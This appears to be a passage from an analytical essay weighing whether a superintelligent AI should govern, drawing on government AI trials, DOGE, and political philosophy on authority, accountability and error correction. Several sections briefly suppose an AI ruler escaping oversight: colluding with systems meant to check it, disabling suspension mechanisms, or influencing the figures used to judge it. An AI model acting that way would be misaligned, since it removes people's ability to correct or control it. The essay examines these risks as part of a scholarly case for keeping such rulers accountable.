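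The UK's Department for Business and Trade looked more closely at its own trial of the same tool. Staff who used it wrote summaries faster and better, but analysed spreadsheets more slowly and less accurately than colleagues without it. The evaluators found no evidence that the time saved had made the department more productive. Both trials used models from 2024, which are now far behind the best. But writing a memo faster doesn't help anyone if it then waits two weeks for a signature, even if a superintelligence wrote it.

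A clearer success came in 2025, when the Scottish government asked the public how to regulate cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers. A tool called Consult sorted more than 2,000 responses into themes, and the UK government, which built it, said the results were nearly identical to those of officials. That could save a lot of tedious work, but the comparison tested how well the tool finds common themes. The political scientist Daniel Berliner, whom Farrell and Shalizi quote, argues that public comments are most valuable when they tell officials something new, and one nurse's account of a complication nobody else has seen isn't a common theme. A fair test would be to add a few such letters to the responses and check whether the tool and the officials find them.

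Other projects failed even though the AI worked. Bullock and colleagues cite a field study in which a model correctly identified fraudulent firms and inspectors confirmed that the firms didn't exist. The tax department had no clear procedure for acting on the findings, so it was still slow and inconsistent in doing so, and a more intelligent model wouldn't have helped it close more fake firms.

Sometimes the tool itself has flaws that appear only when people use it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor discuss a program that American hospitals used to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in its developer's tests but missed about two-thirds of cases in practice. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly predicting what the doctor already suspected.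 A superintelligence shouldn't make that mistake, but the example is a reason not to judge a government system by its developer's tests.

### DOGE and Albania's AI minister

The boldest attempt to use AI on a bureaucracy so far was the Department of Government Efficiency, or DOGE, which Elon Musk led in the early months of Donald Trump's second presidency. Farrell and Shalizi think expectations about AI helped inspire it, along with many political motives. Shortly after the 2024 election, one of them asked a person close to the project whether firing large numbers of experts would endanger national security. The person replied that it wouldn't matter, because AI with general human abilities would arrive in 2026 and make most of the jobs unnecessary. Late in 2026, the best models can do much more than they could in late 2024, but none met an ordinary employee's standard on tasks that Epoch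 AI took from its own work.

In June 2025, ProPublica described a DOGE tool that used a language model to find contracts the Department of Veterans Affairs could cancel. The tool gave the model only about the first 10,000 characters of each contract, and the model valued more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000. The programmer who wrote the tool told ProPublica that nobody should simply run his code and act on the results. A better model would have made fewer mistakes, but no model can work out from the opening pages of a contract what is in the rest of it, and the people in charge had rushed the work.

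DOGE is weak evidence about rule by a benevolent superintelligence, because it had no superintelligence and not everyone would call its goals benevolent. It does show what can happen when a government dismantles an institution expecting AI to replace it soon. If the AI arrives late, or can't do the work without the people who knew why a contract existed, those people will already have left.

Albania has gone furthest, at least in name, toward giving AI a role in government. In September 2025 its prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a minister and said it would rid public tenders of corruption. Diella had started that year as a virtual assistant helping citizens get documents online. The presidential decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, so a person was still accountable for what it did. The appointment is very little evidence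 of how well AI would govern. Better evidence would be, for example, lower prices for the same roads, or more bids from firms without political connections, than in tenders run by people.

Using a machine to choose the winning bids for government contracts might well reduce bribery, since a machine has no use for money. But a corrupt official can write a tender so that only his cousin's company qualifies, and a machine that evaluates bids fairly will then choose that company. To prevent this, the system would have to decide what the government needs to buy, which would give it much more authority than picking the best bid.

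### How fast institutions can change

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, draw a general conclusion from problems like the tax department's. They expect AI to improve quickly, but they think it will transform society only as fast as people and organisations change. They give the example of medicine, where an AI may find promising drugs very quickly but clinical trials still take years.

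Suppose a disability claim takes 60 days. Officials spend 5 of those days reading and deciding, and the other 55 waiting for a doctor's letter, an appointment or a legal deadline. An AI that reads and decides instantly would cut the total to 55 days, about 8 percent less. To do much better, the government has to change the process, perhaps by letting the system read hospital records directly. That requires a new law, a secure connection to every hospital, and patients' consent.

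Kapoor and colleagues don't treat such obstacles as permanent. They criticise people who cite clinical trials as an obstacle without asking whether testing could become faster, for instance by doing some of it in computer simulations. A superintelligence would presumably ask the same question and find better answers.

Agencies will also have to change how they supervise AI. *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations* (2025) points out that public bodies tend to control AI through occasional approvals by separate units. This may suit a program that does the same thing every day, but an agent that plans its own work can do something new an hour after being approved. The paper therefore hypothesizes that existing oversight structures only partly fit such agents.

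A strong reply to all this is that AI doesn't have to wait for the old institutions. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a response to Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier essay, the AI Futures Project expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years and to become so capable that arguments about what it can't do will no longer matter. Bullock and colleagues mention organisations built from the start around hundreds or thousands of AI agents, which might outcompete traditional ones. Instead of retraining the staff of the slow tax department, a government could open a new department with a million trained agents and a procedure for closing fake firms.

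This works best where people are free to switch. A new company can take customers from an old one without its permission, though Ball notes that regulation may protect firms that fail to adapt. A government agency usually has no competitor, and nobody can simply open a rival tax office. A new office would need legal powers, the old office's records and some way to deal with cases already in progress. Software could copy the records overnight, but it couldn't copy what a retiring inspector knows about which builder keeps false accounts unless somebody had asked her.

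Handing power to an AI would remove some of these barriers. An AI adviser has to persuade ministers to reform the tax office, whereas an AI with the final say could order the reform and staff the new office itself. So the argument that organisations change slowly applies less to an AI ruler than to AI used as a tool by today's governments. But even an AI ruler would still face this problem to some extent when reforms require ordinary people to change. Millions of claimants would have to learn a new system, employers would have to report pay in a new form, and some people would refuse to deal with a machine.

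Waiting for the old institutions to reform also has risks. The Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan Part III* predicts that if governments stay as slow as they are now, AI will cause them to break up or shrink to a few core tasks. Private firms might settle disputes, check identities and insure people against disaster before the state finished reforming. These firms would be new institutions staffed by AI, as the reply imagines, but they would serve the people who could pay.

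## Accountability, consent and the correction of mistakes

Suppose a superintelligence has rebuilt the slow tax department and runs it well, but has overtaxed beekeepers for two years. According to the sixth premise, someone would notice the mistake and the government would correct it. Democracies rely on elections, courts, newspapers and complaints to find and correct mistakes, and handing power to a superintelligence could weaken all of them. Some critics object that ability gives nobody the right to rule, an objection that could hold even if the ruler governed well. Others argue that government works worse when nobody can hold it to account. The second objection bears more directly on whether a superintelligence would govern well, but the first is also relevant because people who deny a ruler's right to rule may disobey it.

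### Being right and being in charge

A surgeon who correctly recommends an operation still can't perform it on a competent adult who refuses. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* (2009), the philosopher David Estlund says that a doctor's right to treat people comes mainly from their consent, not from expertise. He calls the step from "I know best" to "I should rule" the "expert/boss fallacy", because knowledge alone doesn't produce authority. He accepts that some people know better than others what a government should do, and even that some other procedure might find the right answer more often than democracy.

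Expertise would justify authority only if some principle connected the two. In *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006), Estlund considers the principle that whoever actually knows best may make and enforce the laws. If Catholic doctrine were true, this principle would let Catholics rule everyone else. He proposes instead that a claim to authority must be acceptable from a wide range of reasonable viewpoints, including many mistaken ones but not crazy or vicious ones, such as a belief in racial supremacy. He doubts that any group's claim to know better than the rest would pass this test.

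The economist Bryan Caplan replied in Cato Unbound (2006) that "because I know best", if true, is a better answer than "because there are more of us". The philosopher Thomas Mulligan argues that Estlund's requirement would defeat democracy too. *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet* describes a reply by Jason Brennan, who thinks ignorant and irrational people shouldn't hold power over others. Brennan's principle would count against many voters, but it wouldn't by itself give an AI the right to replace them.

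Estlund's objection applies however intelligent the system is, because he makes the same argument about a pope with direct access to God's will. A superintelligence might be generally accepted as a flood forecaster, since few reasonable people would doubt a system that had predicted every flood correctly for ten years. But far more would doubt that it knew whether their town should value a hospital above a railway.

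If people voted for a handover, their consent would help justify it, but it wouldn't cover the minority who voted against it or anyone born later. An advocate may find more support in Estlund's own theory, which suggests that a government can have authority without actual consent if it would be wrong to refuse. People with no courts, for example, would be wrong to reject a fair jury system. An advocate could say the same of people who rejected a ruler that would prevent millions of deaths. But a jury's merits are visible to everyone, and its power ends with the verdict. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) warns that authority over political decisions would become unconditional if nobody felt qualified to resist a judgement they regarded as superintelligent.

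### Plato's guardians

Plato wanted wise and public-spirited guardians to rule. The political scientist Robert Dahl, in *On Democracy* (1998), calls guardianship the main rival to democratic ideas. The case for it closely resembles the case for an AI ruler. Dahl accepts that governments need experts, but he wants them "on tap, not on top". Some of his objections to guardianship depend more than others on the guardians being human.

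| Dahl's objection | Does it depend on human weakness? |
|---|---|
| Power corrupts the people who hold it | Mostly |
| No group reliably knows the best means to agreed ends | Mostly |
| Choosing between good ends takes more than scientific knowledge | No |
| Someone has to choose the first guardians and dismiss bad ones | No |
| Rulers neglect people who have no voice | Partly |

Human guardians promote their relatives, and each generation has to find successors. A well-meaning superintelligence might have neither problem, and it might know far more about how to reduce homelessness than any group Dahl had in mind. But choosing between jobs for miners and an untouched wilderness would still require a value judgement.

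The neglect of people without a voice is harder to classify, because it doesn't require bad intentions. Dahl quotes John Stuart Mill, who asked in 1861 whether members of Parliament ever looked at a question "with the eyes of a workingman", though he didn't accuse them of deliberately sacrificing workers. A superintelligence could probably imagine a worker's life much better than a Victorian landowner could. Dahl concludes that no adults can safely give others the power to govern them, but he bases this on the long record of human rulers, which is weaker evidence about a machine.

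### Freedom under a kind master

A tenant whose landlord can evict her at any moment may live happily in her home for thirty years, but she will still be careful what she says to him. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that she is less free than a tenant with a secure lease, even if the landlord never thinks of evicting her. *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit, 2026) traces this idea to Rome, where a slave was unfree however much latitude the master allowed. Freedom as non-domination means that nobody has uncontrolled power to interfere in a person's choices, whether or not anyone uses that power. A state can tax people without dominating them if they share control over the state.

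On this view, a perfectly kind superintelligence would still dominate people who couldn't effectively challenge it. Dickens (2026) similarly argues in *On Democratizing ASI to Preserve Civil Liberties* that people would keep their civil liberties only because whoever controlled such a system allowed it.

One difficulty is that if the mere ability to interfere removed freedom, nobody would ever be free, because a large enough group of neighbours could always gang up on someone. Pettit acknowledges that the philosopher Niko Kolodny has challenged the role this idea should play in deciding what the state ought to do. Someone could also accept that domination is bad but think it worth accepting in exchange for curing most diseases. Still, the objection concerns the relation between ruler and ruled, so making the ruler cleverer or kinder doesn't answer it. The ruler would have to give up some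 power, perhaps by letting a court suspend it by a means it couldn't disable, and it would then no longer have the final say.

### Six tests for an AI authority

*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Tony Rost, 2026) combines several of these concerns into six tests and applies them to a much milder arrangement than Alexander's "God". In this arrangement, a superintelligence does one defined job, such as checking that countries keep a treaty. It tries to do that job properly, people can override it, and its mandate has to be renewed periodically.

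| Test | What it requires | Rost's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | The system has a defensible claim to authority, including reasons citizens can assess | Structural failure that needs new theory |
| Accountability | Someone can demand explanations and impose penalties | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | People can correct the system or shut it down | Depends on technical progress, though disputed |
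| Non-domination | Citizens can effectively contest its decisions | Structural failure that needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | It decides only what lower levels of government can't handle | Structural failure that better design might repair |
| Resilience | Government keeps working if the system fails | Structural failure that better design might repair |

Rost calls a failure structural if it comes from the gap in ability and persists however people build the system. Subsidiarity fails because success encourages people to expand the system's powers. If it handles treaties superbly, parliaments may lawfully give it ports, then energy, then health, until little remains for them to decide. Rost thinks independent judges could enforce the limits of its mandate. Resilience fails because a single system is a single point of failure. Several systems that check each other might solve that, provided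 they didn't collude.

His most useful observation is that safeguards which normally work separately could fail together. A central bank may explain itself badly, but legislators can still question and replace its governor. Overseers of a superintelligence would have to be able to evaluate it to understand its reasons, judge its performance or contest its decisions, so without that ability they would lose all three safeguards.

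The verdict on legitimacy is more doubtful, because it assumes that people couldn't follow the system's reasoning even if they could see all of it. A mathematician can often check a proof that she could never have found, and a superintelligence might likewise discover a policy by methods nobody understands and then give reasons that anyone can check. Rost accepts that legitimacy would no longer be a structural failure if the problem were only a lack of tools for seeing inside the system. He also rejects a proposal if it fails any one of the six tests, while admitting that existing institutions don't meet them all perfectly.

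### Authority as a service

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz offers the best reply on the AI's behalf. On his service conception, an authority is legitimate when it helps people do what they already have reason to do. *The Service Conception* (Kirby, 2017) identifies three conditions, which a flood warning can illustrate. A resident must do better by following the authority's orders than by watching the river and deciding for herself. Acting correctly must matter more than making her own choice, as it does when leaving a flooded street but not when choosing a husband. And the order must rest on reasons that already apply to her, such as her wish to stay alive.

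None of this requires her to understand hydrology. Raz's account therefore suits a superintelligence well, and it gives a firmer basis to Alexander's picture of the state as a service provider. But in 2006 Raz added that "the legitimacy of an authority must be knowable to its subjects." Subjects need a reliable way to judge whether the authority serves them better than they could serve themselves.

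Kirby finds Raz inconsistent about this condition because other parts of Raz's work seem not to require it. Dropping it would help the AI, but a person could then owe obedience to a ruler that she had no good reason to trust. Raz says people still use their own judgement when they follow an authority, and it would be hard to say that of her. Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, doubts that people can always meet the condition, partly because they may have no common scale for comparing the value of a better decision with the value of making their own. *Authority and Expertise* adds that an expert's orders are useless if people find it no easier to identify what the expert requires than to work out the matter themselves.

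Residents can check flood warnings fairly easily by seeing whether a flood follows. To judge a thirty-year pension reform, they would have to know how the country would have done without it. Rost points out that a superintelligence might change so much at once that nobody could make this comparison, and that it might also influence the figures people used to judge it. Raz's argument therefore supports giving an AI authority subject by subject, where people can see its record. That could cover a lot of government, but the argument doesn't justify giving an AI the final say over everything.

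### Removing a government

In *On the Theory of Democracy* (Der Spiegel, 1987), Karl Popper argued that what matters is whether people can remove a government without bloodshed. He thought philosophers since Plato had been wrong to ask who should rule. A government that can lose office has a strong incentive to keep people content, and a party that loses badly often has to change. He therefore preferred systems in which two main parties compete and voters can clearly reject one of them.

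Elections give politicians who want to keep their jobs an incentive to govern well, which a well-meaning superintelligence might not need. But elections also end policies that a government sincerely believes in. A minister who is convinced that a failing school reform works may persist with it because he means well, and voters can remove him without first persuading him that he is wrong. This part of Popper's case applies to any ruler that can persist in a mistake.

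Popper also wanted a strong opposition, because voters may keep a bad government if they have nothing better to put in its place. That could be a serious problem after a handover to an AI. If the AI had run every ministry for thirty years, few people would remember how to do the work, and removing it might be legal but ruinous. Rost gives the contrasting example of Cincinnatus, whom the Romans made dictator in 458 BC. He dealt with a military crisis in sixteen days and resigned, and Rome still had its Senate and ordinary magistrates to take over.

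### Famine and bad news

The best-known evidence that accountability saves lives comes from Amartya Sen, who states in *Democracy as a Universal Value* (1999) that no substantial famine has ever occurred in an independent democracy with a relatively free press. India had its last famine in 1943, under British rule. In China's famine under Mao, the policies responsible went uncorrected for three years because no opposition party or independent newspaper could attack them.

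Sen's explanation is partly about incentives, since a government that faces elections can't safely ignore starvation. A benevolent superintelligence would want to feed people anyway, but it would still need to know that they were hungry. Fan, Xiong and Zhou found in *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (2016) that local officials in Mao's time inflated harvest figures as they competed to suit his hopes. A superintelligence could measure fields by satellite and would have no vanity for officials to flatter. It would need fewer journalists to report on harvests, but satellite pictures might not show a hungry family whose neighbours had hidden grain.

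The historical pattern is open to dispute. *Democracy, News Media, and Famine Prevention* (Myhrvold-Hanssen, 2003) examines Sen's claim against events in the Indian state of Bihar in 1966–67, and notes that the claim relies partly on assumptions about human motivation. Accountability also doesn't improve every result. Sen thinks the evidence shows no clear relation between democracy and economic growth in either direction, and he values democracy most as protection when things go wrong.

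Another reason he gives for public debate is that people work out what they need by talking to each other. In the Indian state of Kerala, wide discussion of the burdens of large families, especially for young women, helped bring fertility down to 1.7 children per woman without coercion, compared with 1.9 in China. A superintelligence could contribute to such a discussion, but it couldn't simply work out the conclusion in advance, because people's views change as they talk.

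### Policies that need willing people

Most laws work only because most people obey them even when no one is checking. The psychologist Tom Tyler interviewed 1,575 people in Chicago in 1984. Those who regarded the authorities as legitimate were more likely to say that they obeyed the law, and people's views of legitimacy depended heavily on whether they thought the police and courts acted fairly. Because people were reporting their own behavior, they may have overstated how often they obeyed. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues that decisions without an understandable justification look arbitrary even when they are correct, and that this erodes the beliefs on which legitimacy depends.

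A difference in how many people obey could outweigh a large difference in skill. Suppose an AI orders the right evacuation in 99 percent of floods, but only 70 percent of residents obey. About 69 percent of the people in danger get out in time. If a mayor is right in 90 percent of floods and 95 percent of residents obey, about 86 percent get out in time. The AI would match the mayor if 86 percent of residents obeyed it, and a long run of correct warnings might well raise obedience to that level.

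This weakness lies in the people governed, so a more intelligent ruler would still face it. Such a ruler could explain itself better than any mayor, or it could enforce every order with cameras and fines. Enforcement might empty the street before the flood, but it would work less well when the government needed people to volunteer information, such as which elderly neighbour hadn't answered her door.

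### Whether many heads beat the best one

Another argument for including ordinary people is that they may solve problems an expert can't. The economist Lu Hong and the social scientist Scott Page proved a theorem to this effect in 2004. Suppose a town has four possible bus plans, worth 1, 2, 3 and 4. Each of three planners starts from one plan and improves it as far as they can. The table shows the values they reach.

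| Starting plan | Gita | Hugo | Iris |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Average | 3.75 | 2.75 | 3.25 |

Gita is the most able, but she can't improve plan 3, and ten copies of her couldn't either. Hugo and Iris are less able, but together they always reach the best plan, because Iris turns plans 1 and 2 into plan 3 and Hugo turns plan 3 into plan 4.

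The theorem assumes that no planner always finds the best plan alone, that at least one planner can improve any plan that isn't the best, and that one type of planner is the ablest. If the pool is large enough and has many planners of each type, the top scorers will all be of that type. A large enough random group will almost certainly include every type, so it will do better than the group of top scorers.

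The political theorist Hélène Landemore used this result in *Democratic Reason* (2013) to argue that democracies can make better decisions than small groups of experts, because including more people usually brings in more ways of thinking. The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in 2014 that the theorem has very little content. It assumes that someone can always improve the plan, and it compares a varied group with what amounts to one person copied many times, so the conclusion follows almost immediately. Diverse groups may still make better decisions, but her criticism means that the theorem can't establish that they do.

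The theorem is even less help against a superintelligence. If the system found plan 4 from every starting point, the first assumption would fail and no group could beat it. If it sometimes got stuck, people might still help, especially since copies of one AI tend to think alike. Rost notes that Landemore's argument assumes everyone has the same kind of mind, and leaves open what happens when one participant's abilities are of a different kind. The planners also agree on which bus plan is better, whereas Ana, Ben and Chloe ranked the hospital, the railway and the tax cut differently. At most, the theorem is a reason for Gita to consult Hugo, which she could do without giving him a vote.

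### Right 99 percent of the time

Suppose an AI ruler makes 10,000 decisions a year and gets 99 percent of them right, but nobody else can tell which 100 are wrong. Suppose also that a human government would get 90 percent right and make 1,000 mistakes. A human veto over the AI would then do harm. If people reversed a tenth of its decisions without being able to spot the bad ones, they would typically undo 990 good decisions and 10 bad ones, raising the year's mistakes from 100 to 1,080.

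The comparison changes if mistakes stay in force until someone corrects them. Suppose the human government corrects half of its standing mistakes each year. Their number then levels off at 2,000, where it corrects 1,000 a year and makes 1,000 new ones. If the AI never finds its own mistakes, they grow by 100 a year, reaching 2,000 after twenty years and 5,000 after fifty. More generally, the number settles at

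standing mistakes = new mistakes per year / share corrected per year

The AI makes a tenth as many new mistakes, so in the long run it would match the human government by correcting 5 percent of its standing mistakes each year. If it corrected 20 percent, it would have 500 standing mistakes. A superintelligence could probably manage this by reviewing old decisions, provided its errors were unrelated to one another. If they came from a consistent bias, such as a wrong idea of what it costs to keep bees, it could easily repeat them when it reviewed the decisions. Counting mistakes also gives them all equal weight, although one of the hundred might be a grain policy that starves a province.

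In practice, few serious mistakes would be completely undetectable. The beekeepers would know they couldn't pay their tax bills, even if they couldn't find the error in the calculation. Suppose people complain about 90 percent of the wrong decisions and 10 percent of the right ones. That makes 1,080 complaints, of which only 90, or about 8 percent, are justified. Reversing every decision that drew a complaint would leave 1,000 mistakes. It would be much better to have someone investigate each complaint, perhaps with a different AI that didn't share the ruler's assumptions.

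The assumption that the ruler is right 99 percent of the time also needs evidence. If nobody could detect its errors, nobody could tell it from a ruler that was right 90 percent of the time. Auditors could test it on decisions whose results they could check. If they found no mistakes in a random sample of 300, they could be about 95 percent confident that its error rate on such decisions was below 1 percent. They would learn much less about the decisions they couldn't check, and checking more of those might require abilities that only the ruler had.
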